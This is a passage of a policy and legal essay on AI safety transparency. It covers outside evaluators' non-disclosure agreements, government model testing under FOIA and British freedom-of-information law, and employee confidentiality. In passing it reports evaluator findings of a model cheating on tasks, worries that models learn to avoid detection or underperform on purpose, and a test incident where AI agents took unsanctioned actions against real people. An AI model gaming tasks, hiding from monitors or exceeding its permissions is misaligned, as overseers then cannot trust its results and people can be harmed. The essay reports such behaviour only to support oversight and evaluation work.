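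In *Horne*, however, the Court distinguished the taking of raisins from laws that require sellers of hazardous products to disclose information about the hazards. A biological test score fits that description well because it measures a danger of the product, but a list of the novels in a training set doesn't fit. Koh went further and applied *Monsanto* to drug prices, but the Supreme Court may review her ruling. A cautious legislature should therefore make a licence depend only on disclosing information about serious risks, and use a separate law to require information for other purposes, such as enforcing copyright.

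Legislatures can also avoid the problem by requiring less disclosure. Musser argues that they sometimes choose transparency because they cannot agree on a standard, and that a numerical standard or ordinary liability for harm might do more good and reveal fewer secrets. For example, a law could forbid releasing a model that scores above a set threshold. Only an official or auditor would have to see the score, so the law would be easier to defend against a takings claim, but the public would again learn little.

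If a company sues anyway, Musser suggests that the state could rely on older exceptions to the duty to compensate. Governments need not always pay for property they take in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom when they regulate to protect public health. Rules on disclosing safety tests might qualify, though no court has decided this. The argument would be much stronger for requiring disclosure of a dangerous biological result than of a general summary of training data.

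### Trade treaties and source code

Trade agreements add a narrower limit. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, generally bars each government from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting a company from one of the other two countries sell its software. Regulators and courts may still demand code for a specific investigation or case if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The rule would not help xAI against California, because xAI is American and because test scores and summaries of training data are not source code. It could matter if Canada required American developers to hand over their training code before selling a model there.

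## Reading and negotiating an outside evaluator's non-disclosure agreement

Disclosure laws make developers report on themselves. An outside evaluator can check those reports and notice what they leave out, but it usually sees an unreleased model only if the developer invites it. The developer will normally want the evaluator to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) first. Outsiders rarely get to read these contracts, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints passages from the company's agreements with evaluators.

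### What evaluators need to see

An evaluator can test a released model without an NDA. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has done so with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, and only the three of DeepSeek and Qwen models had no company involvement. An evaluator that waits for the release cannot influence it, and if the developer keeps the weights private, the evaluator can test only the version with safeguards.

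Before release, an evaluator may want a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during development. It may also want a version without safeguards, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for an inability. Reading the model's written reasoning can show whether the model is underperforming on purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early snapshots, let those working on biology and cybersecurity test the model with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read its reasoning.

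To answer some questions, evaluators need access to the company as well as the model. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained that a model that misbehaves less often may only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out, because the answer depends on the company's internal systems.

Developers have good reasons to want an NDA before they share details that could help a rival or an attacker. It also keeps their trade secrets legally protected, which matters even if they trust the evaluator. METR accepts that developers should be able to check a report for accidental disclosure of intellectual property, but what else the contract lets them do is a harder question.

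### What OpenAI's clauses allow

OpenAI published three passages that it calls illustrative. Two of them, a clause on research publications and a general confidentiality clause, use the term "Supplier" for the evaluator. The other, which contains a two-year limit, uses the terms "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". The passages therefore appear to come from at least two forms of agreement, and an evaluator should not assume that a right in one form eases a restriction in another.

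The research-publications clause lets the evaluator use its work for research and publication if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. The approval requirement is the most restrictive because it applies even to papers that contain nothing confidential. As published, the clause sets no deadline for written approval, so OpenAI can block a paper by not answering. The clause also does not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing, though OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

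The same clause makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. The results of a test that the evaluator designed and ran itself can therefore be OpenAI's confidential information. This depends on whether OpenAI has released the model by the evaluator's proposed publication date, and the definition covers individual versions and snapshots. OpenAI may never release a version without safeguards, so the results that reveal most about a model's dangerous abilities could stay confidential after the product is on sale.

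The general confidentiality clause covers almost everything an evaluator learns about OpenAI while doing the work, including its finances, customers and research. It also covers all of the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement. It exempts information that is public, that the evaluator already had, or that the evaluator properly received from someone else. The published wording has no end date and no exception for warning a regulator, though other parts of the contract may include them.

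Keeping the terms secret weakens evaluators when they negotiate, because OpenAI knows what it has offered each of them but they cannot show one another their contracts. Secrecy also prevents readers from knowing whether OpenAI could have blocked a report, unless the company lets the evaluator tell them.

The two-year clause is more generous. The duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the researcher must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. The researcher does not need OpenAI's approval to publish noncommercial work based on the publicly available version of a model. The clause also permits disclosures that a law or court requires, if the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

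However, the exception for trade secrets forces the researcher to guess whether a court would consider the information a trade secret. A test score has a weak claim to that status and a training method has a strong one, but OpenAI could sue over either. It is also unclear when the two years begin for a result the researcher produced, because OpenAI "discloses" a document when it hands the document over but may learn of a test result from the researcher. A start date in the contract would remove the doubt.

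### A dangerous result from an early snapshot

Suppose an evaluator tests snapshot A of a new model in March and gets the bad biological result from the earlier example. The developer retrains the model and releases snapshot B in June. It never releases A. If OpenAI's published terms applied, the evaluator could publish the following:

| | Under the research-publications clause | Under the two-year clause |
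|---|---|---|
| Results from A, before the release of B | Only what the developer approves in writing | The same |
| Results from A, when B comes out | The same, because A is still not public | The same |
| New tests of B after its release | Results that the developer approves in writing | Noncommercial research, without approval |
| Results from A, three years later | Only what the developer approves, since the clause has no time limit | Everything that is not a trade secret |

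If the developer had released A itself, A's outputs would no longer be confidential under the research-publications clause, but the evaluator would still need approval to publish. The two-year clause would let the evaluator freely publish noncommercial research based on the released version.

The developer would say that nobody outside the company can use A, and that publishing its score would mislead people about B. That is a fair reason to make the evaluator state clearly which snapshot it tested, but not to keep the result secret permanently. Employees may still use A inside the company, and a thief could steal it. A's score also matters for judging B, because readers would want to know whether retraining removed the dangerous knowledge or only taught the model to refuse. Other companies that train similar models may face the same danger.

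The report that SB 53 requires when B is released might disclose some of this, because an NDA is not a ground for redaction. But the developer could argue that a test of A was not an assessment of B. The evaluator's best option is probably to repeat the test on B, publish that result, and ask for permission to add a sentence about A. Publishing the result from A without permission would risk a suit for breach of contract.

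### How OpenAI has used its right of approval

METR has described two reviews by OpenAI in some detail. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to examine the company's tests of whether a malicious user could make gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, dangerous by retraining it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR was still dissatisfied on one urgent point, that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the company's "High" level of capability. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not reveal them.

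METR's account of this originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI had METR remove the mention, saying that drafts are confidential. METR kept its criticism and disclosed the edit in a footnote, so readers know that OpenAI had something removed but not how the draft differed from the published paper. Knowing the differences might have helped them judge whether the criticism was fair.

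OpenAI also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover confidentiality and intellectual property, not conclusions about risk, and it says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR still reported that the model cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The cheating made it almost impossible to say how capable the model was. The length of task it could complete half the time was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

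These reports show that OpenAI has let evaluators publish bad news, but not whether it has ever blocked a report, because the public might never have heard of a blocked one. The same is true of the reports by Apollo Research on OpenAI's o1 model and by Irregular on GPT-5, which OpenAI lists as examples of work published after its review. METR warned readers not to rely on its evaluation as "robust formal oversight", since OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that depended on non-public information. An informal understanding may also not hold if staff change or a result is much worse.

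### Redaction without a veto

Evaluators have tried to write better rules together. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR (2026) helped launch, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard.

SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication, and the developer can identify confidential business information to redact. But developers "have no authority" to redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio keeps control of its methods and analysis, states which versions of the model it could use, and tells readers if its access was inadequate or if redactions materially affect its conclusions. It consults outside experts but decides for itself what would be too dangerous to publish. It also keeps some test questions secret so that developers cannot train on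 them. Double-blind evaluation would address this concern from both sides.

An evaluator's policy does not bind a developer unless the contract includes it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. OpenAI could have refused to approve SecureBio's reports under the research-publications clause. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or OpenAI may not have objected.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted an agreement that gave them no right to reject an outside evaluator's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside the four companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and they received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. However, any of them could have withdrawn silently before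 approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto publication of the team's conclusions. It could still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An assessment METR published in November, based on work it had done at the company since August, showed how much that power matters.

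| | Can the developer block the report? | Can the evaluator tell readers about redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research-publications clause | Yes | The clause gives no such right |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, if conclusions depend on non-public information | METR disclosed the review and its limits |
| METR's pilot with four developers | No, but a company could withdraw silently | Yes, though METR noted only the most important |
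| METR's assessment of Anthropic | No | Yes, including whether findings depended on redacted material |
| SecureBio's rules | No | Yes, including whether they affect the conclusions |

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of the METR team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

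Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to tell readers this and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's own view.

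Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because METR saw internal training metrics and test scores of unreleased models. Faster rivals could also add to the risk that METR was measuring. But the same information shows how quickly that risk is growing, so a single passage can be both confidential business information and an unfavourable finding. A rule like SecureBio's, which depends on whether the developer wants to conceal bad news, gives no clear answer here. A contract that lists what the developer may redact would be easier to apply. It could let the developer redact training methods, but never the evaluator's conclusions or scores on tests for dangerous capabilities.

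Even with these redactions, the public learned something from METR's access. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to reach from the public version alone.

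### Whether deep access depends on secrecy

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI says that NDAs enable it to share non-public information. METR's experience largely supports these arguments. In the four-company pilot, it got access to each developer's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage its work. To protect such material, METR (2026) sorts it into six levels of confidentiality and lets only a few people see the most sensitive.

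This supports a duty of confidentiality, but not a veto over publication. METR says the pilot gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier work with developers. Four of the largest developers gave up the veto while showing METR more, so access does not depend on a veto. A critical review did not end METR's relationship with Anthropic either. In May, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about risk. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months later.

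Access still depends heavily on what a developer is willing to show. For gpt-oss, OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests in the autumn assessment, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, describes outside assessments as a complement to companies' internal ones, to be used "where appropriate". Under the EU's Code of Practice, however, developers whose models could pose systemic risks must give outside evaluators free access to test them, according to Fortune (2026).

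A good contract also doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back. METR takes no payment for this work, but it admits that its need for good relations with companies affected the pilot. It set a high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. OpenAI offers to pay all of its evaluators, though never according to their results, and SecureBio accepts funding for some of its work and discloses it. The more an evaluator depends on one developer, the less it will probably use its contractual right to criticise that developer.

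Some people doubt that confidential access can settle the most important questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so two competent evaluators could read the same evidence differently. The argument is strong for METR's assessment of Anthropic, on which the team did not fully agree, but weaker for a biological test with a clear score and threshold. A developer that won't publish the evidence for a contested judgment could at least let a second evaluator examine it.

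### Terms to ask for

An evaluator could use the following checklist before signing:

1. The definition of confidential information is narrow. It lists protected subjects, such as weights, training methods and security details, instead of covering everything the evaluator learns. It leaves out the evaluator's conclusions, its scores for dangerous capabilities and the terms on which it works.
2. The developer has a fixed time to review the report, perhaps ten business days. If it does not reply, the evaluator may publish.
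3. The developer has no veto over findings. It can request redactions only on the listed subjects and must give a reason for each, and a neutral expert settles disagreements quickly.
4. The evaluator may always disclose that it tested the model, that the developer withheld or removed something, and whether this affects its conclusions. It may also disclose that the developer ended the work early.
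5. Results from an unreleased snapshot become publishable on a fixed date, or when the developer releases another model from the same training run, whichever comes first.
6. The evaluator may report a serious danger to a named regulator without the developer's permission, and may include confidential details that the regulator needs.

A small evaluator may not get all of these terms. If it has to choose, it should insist on the right to say that something was withheld. A developer will hesitate to use the other restrictions to block a report if the evaluator can announce that it tested the model and is not allowed to publish what it found. A developer's right to withdraw silently would defeat this protection, so the evaluator should refuse it or at least make it expire before testing begins.

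An evaluator most needs a route to a regulator when publication would be too slow or too dangerous. If it discovers a week before release that a model can help novices make a weapon, it should not publish the details, but it may urgently need to tell someone who can act on them. OpenAI's two-year clause permits disclosures "required by law or court order", which would not cover a voluntary warning. The contract should therefore name the agency and say that the evaluator can contact it first.

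## Finding out what a government test of a model showed

A government may find out that a model is dangerous by testing it, without a warning from an outside evaluator. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of this testing, by agreement with the developers of new models. Outsiders who want to know what CAISI found can wait for it to publish a report or request one under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). But CAISI has published little about American models in 2026, and a FOIA request faces several legal obstacles.

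### What CAISI agreed with developers

The first two agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the government access to major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration later renegotiated both to reflect its own priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

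By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, officials from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. So CAISI could run the biological test from the earlier example on the version of the model most likely to do badly on it.

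The announcements do not include the text of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may delay or block a report, how long CAISI must keep a result secret, or whether the agreements are legally binding. A week after the May announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, had removed details of the new agreements from its site.

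### Which results became public

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The following year, CAISI left more of the reporting to the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for the security improvements that followed from CAISI's tests. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's post credited the work with insights into two new vulnerabilities. Such posts are useful, but a company can choose which findings to mention in them.

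In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the instruction to worries that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

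That is not quite right, because CAISI has kept publishing evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared in July, with a 21-page report that describes the benchmarks and how CAISI ran them. A joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed six days later. All the evaluation reports since May 2026 on NIST's list of the centre's publications concern Chinese models. (The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though NIST still uses the old initials in places.)

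American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models carried out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached 28.5. The text doesn't break down the American result by model, so readers can't tell from it which company's model got furthest on average.

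### What a NIST agreement can promise

The best public guide to NIST's terms is a template it published in 2023 for its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought companies, universities and nonprofits together to work on testing methods. The template is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party, governed by its own statutory secrecy rules. It covers membership of the consortium. National-security tests of specific models are covered by separate agreements, in which Anthropic and OpenAI may have accepted quite different terms.

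The template defines proprietary information as trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, much as the law on CRADAs does. This definition is far narrower than the OpenAI clause that covers nearly everything an evaluator learns. A member must also mark information as proprietary, so a developer that sent NIST an unmarked description of its training methods could lose the agreement's protection. Before publishing results, a party must give the others 30 days to review the text, a deadline that OpenAI's published clause on research doesn't include.

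The template also allows disclosure required by law, including under FOIA. NIST could not remove this exception by contract, because an agency cannot promise to withhold a record that someone has a legal right to see. But an assurance of privacy from the agency makes it easier to argue that FOIA does not require disclosure.

These terms may have changed. In a May 2026 notice, NIST refocused the consortium and warned existing members that they might have to sign amendments. The consortium's current page offers the template to qualifying applicants.

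NIST can test a company's model with or without a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and which it does could determine whether the public gets to see a test score. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a public agreement for a different programme that evaluates outside models, relies on statutes other than the CRADA statute. CAISI has a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on confidential testing methods, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's work with CAISI as "cooperative research". But Anthropic and OpenAI originally signed memoranda of understanding, which need not be CRADAs.

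### One request for a test report

Suppose CAISI tests a model before release and gets the bad biological result from the earlier example. A journalist asks NIST for the report. The report contains the developer's technical description of the model, CAISI's score, and the laboratory methods CAISI used. FOIA entitles her to every part that no exemption covers and that NIST can reasonably separate from the rest. She does not have to say why she wants it.

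NIST would probably consider Exemption 4 first. It covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court ended the need to show substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received through the food-stamp programme. The Court let the government withhold the figures because the shops kept them private and the government had assured them of privacy. It left open whether such an assurance is always necessary.

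A developer's general promises to be open will not help the journalist much. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* describes *Flyers Rights v. FAA*, a 2023 case in which an appeals court held that broad promises of transparency did not destroy Boeing's expectation of confidentiality for records about the 737 MAX's return to service after two fatal crashes. System cards in which the developer published earlier biological scores would help her more, because they would make it harder for the developer to argue that it customarily keeps such scores private.

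Her best argument is that CAISI produced the score itself by testing the model, so it did not obtain the score from the developer. In 2010, a federal appeals court rejected a similar use of Exemption 4 by the Federal Reserve, which wanted to withhold details of its emergency lending. The court held that the Fed had generated the information by making the loans and had not obtained it from the borrowing banks. NIST could still withhold passages that would reveal something the developer had supplied. This probably covers the technical description, which reveals much more than a bare score does.

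Since 2016, FOIA has also generally required an agency to foresee some harm from disclosure to an interest that the exemption protects before withholding a record. Judges have disagreed about what this adds to Exemption 4. Some require harm to the company's business, while others have treated the loss of privacy as enough.

If CAISI ran the test under a CRADA, the journalist's argument about the score may fail. The CRADA statute, section 3710a of Title 15 of the US Code, forbids the laboratory to disclose confidential commercial information received from its partner, and sets no time limit. A separate provision lets the laboratory protect information that the research produces from FOIA for up to five years, if that information would have been confidential had it come from the partner. This closes the gap that Exemption 4 leaves. NIST doesn't have to use this power, and the journalist could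 argue that a danger score would not have been confidential commercial information even if it had come from the partner. But if she lost, a score from March 2026 could stay secret until March 2031, by which time hardly anyone would still be using the model.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it risky for an official to release the score anyway, even if they think the public ought to know. A federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and removed from their job. The Act does not apply when FOIA requires disclosure, but courts have generally read it to cover at least whatever falls under Exemption 4, so an agency usually can't waive that exemption. The developer can also sue to stop a release, and agencies normally warn companies in time to object. Prosecutions seem to be very rare, but an official who withholds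 too much faces almost no personal risk, so a cautious official will withhold the score.

Congress could remove this risk fairly easily, since the Act punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law". Baker Botts notes that the National Transportation Safety Board may disclose accident data even when it includes trade secrets. Adding a sentence to the law that gives CAISI the same authority to disclose its scores would make those disclosures lawful under this Act. The change might need to apply only to future tests, for the reasons that decided Monsanto's case.

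If officials have properly classified the report, Exemption 1 allows NIST to withhold it regardless of these arguments about business information, and judges rarely second-guess the government on national security. CAISI's laboratory methods might well justify classification. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. The Supreme Court made this clear in 2011, when it rejected the Navy's main ground for withholding maps of where it stored explosives. Officials who want to keep a dangerous method secret therefore have a strong reason to classify it. The problem is that if they also classify the model's score, NIST could withhold that too.

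| Part of the report | Without a CRADA | With a CRADA | If properly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's technical description | Probably secret under Exemption 4 | Secret, with no time limit | Secret |
| CAISI's score | Good case for release | NIST may be able to withhold it for up to five years | Secret |
| CAISI's laboratory methods | Exemption 4 fits badly | The five-year rule may not fit either, unless the methods have commercial value | Secret |

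The journalist may find the result elsewhere, such as in the report that SB 53 requires when a large developer releases a model. The company might omit the result from that report, arguing that its agreement with CAISI is a federal contract that conflicts with SB 53 and so would override it. That argument would be weak if the agreement is a non-binding memorandum.

### What happened to a real request

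A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy shows how the government has used several of these exemptions. The nonprofit wanted the rules for testing models rather than the results of a test. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from a Republican senator (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). It also called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to their models. The White House finished that framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but had not released it a month later (CBS News, 2026, *White House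 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Protect Democracy asked for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It sued on September 1, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* by Allen (2026), a member of its staff. Within two weeks the government produced 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed by these pages. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government still declined to hand over the key documents.

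Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal, which came on October 30. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions the government claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secret under another statute) and 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
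| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials wrote the 28 messages, so the government did not obtain them from a company. It invokes Exemption 4 by arguing that the names in them come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. NIST could respond to the journalist's request with a similar argument, that a test score comes from a model the developer supplied in confidence. That argument would be weaker, because the lists contained the customers' names, whereas no developer gave CAISI its score. For Exemption 3, the government relied on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. That law could also protect parts of a hacking test but would be an odd basis for withholding results from a biological one. Bot Mutiny found no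 court ruling on any of these claims.

The lawsuit did produce some information, because the government supplied an index describing each record it withheld, as courts often require in FOIA cases. The index gave the framework's title, date and length, and showed that officials had been telling developers which partners could use a model early. A journalist who sued for test reports might similarly learn how many there were and when CAISI wrote them, unless the government refused even to confirm that they existed.

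She could wait months for a response. FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the national backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year. Even simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. Protect Democracy got its refusal in only 12 weeks, probably because it sued.

### Asking in Britain instead

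The UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same models and tells the public more. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with several developers, and the institute says those with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with it. But the memoranda describe broad aims and don't set out who may see or publish the results of a particular test.

The institute also publishes results for American models by name. On April 13, 2026, it posted its findings on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools the results of two years of testing. The institute has also published an incident report on one of its own cyber tests, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But the institute decides what to publish,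 so a requester may want a result it has left out.

Because the institute is part of a government department, Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The journalist would have a better legal position on commercial secrecy under this act than under American law. Section 43 lets the department withhold a trade secret, or information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. American officials applying Exemption 4 do not have to weigh the public interest.

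Section 41 protects information the department obtained from someone else in confidence, if disclosing it would give that person grounds to sue. It contains no separate public-interest test, but a court deciding whether the developer could sue would ask whether the public interest justified the disclosure. The exemption applies much more readily to a developer's technical documents than to a score the institute produced. The department could also argue that the score is part of continuing research it intends to publish, or that releasing it would endanger national security. Both of those exemptions normally require the department to weigh the public interest too. Information from Britain's intelligence agencies has nearly complete protection, and a separate exemption covers material the United States supplied in confidence, which could hinder requests about joint tests.

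If the department refused, the journalist could complain to the Information Commissioner without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer, and then appeal to a tribunal. She does not have to be British to use the British law. If both countries have tested a model, she should probably file requests in both.

### Whether publication would end voluntary testing

The most practical argument for secrecy is that no American law requires developers to let CAISI test their models. If CAISI published a damaging score, the company could withhold its next model or provide only the version with safeguards. The government and the public would then both know less. Under secrecy, the public at least benefits when a developer quietly fixes a problem that CAISI has found.

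This could happen, but developers have tolerated considerable publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the American institute after the joint reports of 2024. Microsoft announced agreements with both governments after the British institute had published its results for Mythos. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026 OpenAI called for the government to strengthen CAISI. The four developers in METR's pilot accepted an outside evaluator's report, which they had no right to block. These cases don't prove that a company would tolerate publication of a result it badly wanted to hide, since Anthropic had itself drawn attention to what Mythos could do. But they suggest that developers have their own reasons for wanting government testing, and that a duty to publish scores would not drive most of them away.

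Officials also worry that results could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the steps of a biological test, or a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, but a much weaker reason to withhold scores, as the government's own reports on Chinese models show. In its assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI reported that the model had once completed the whole simulated network attack by itself, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a way in. CAISI published this on July 23, four days before the weights were due to be released for public download. If that was safe to publish, it is hard to see why a similar score for an American model would be too dangerous, when the developer controls access to the model and can add safeguards.

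The difference may be that Moonshot had no confidentiality agreement with CAISI. If so, the reason for secrecy would be such an agreement rather than the danger, and the government can negotiate a different one.

Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether CAISI does its job well. CAISI has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, and if they did, the public would have nothing to compare with the developer's account. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists checking companies' safety claims as one of the main purposes of independent testing. If the results stay secret, officials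 can use them to check those claims, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model can't.

Government decisions about individual models can also have large effects. In June 2026, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called chaotic. A company that thinks officials have treated it worse than a rival cannot show this without seeing how both models scored. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not have to accept AI's results on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify. Budd, who supports the administration's work on securing infrastructure, asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible because other researchers build on its findings. CAISI could meet much of this demand by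 publishing a score when the model goes on sale, while still keeping its methods secret and giving the developer time to fix any flaws.

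## Speaking out as a current or former employee

An employee who saw the bad biological result has the information the journalist wanted from CAISI, but telling her would probably break a contract, and the company could fire or sue the employee for it. The law makes exceptions for people who report wrongdoing to the authorities, but most of them apply only if the employee suspects the company has broken the law.

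### What staff promise

AI developers, like most technology companies, generally have new employees sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement typically covers almost everything non-public that an employee learns at work, whether or not it is a trade secret, and still applies after she leaves. If she breaks it, the company can sue her. The company can also fire her if she still works there, because American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid.

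If the information is a trade secret, the company can sue for misappropriation as well. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, but prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and a person who wants to warn the public seldom has that intent.

Some companies also ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement promise, often in return for severance pay. The promise forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. A former researcher could break it by saying that a published system card shows a model to be unsafe.

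### How OpenAI changed its exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and keep it secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

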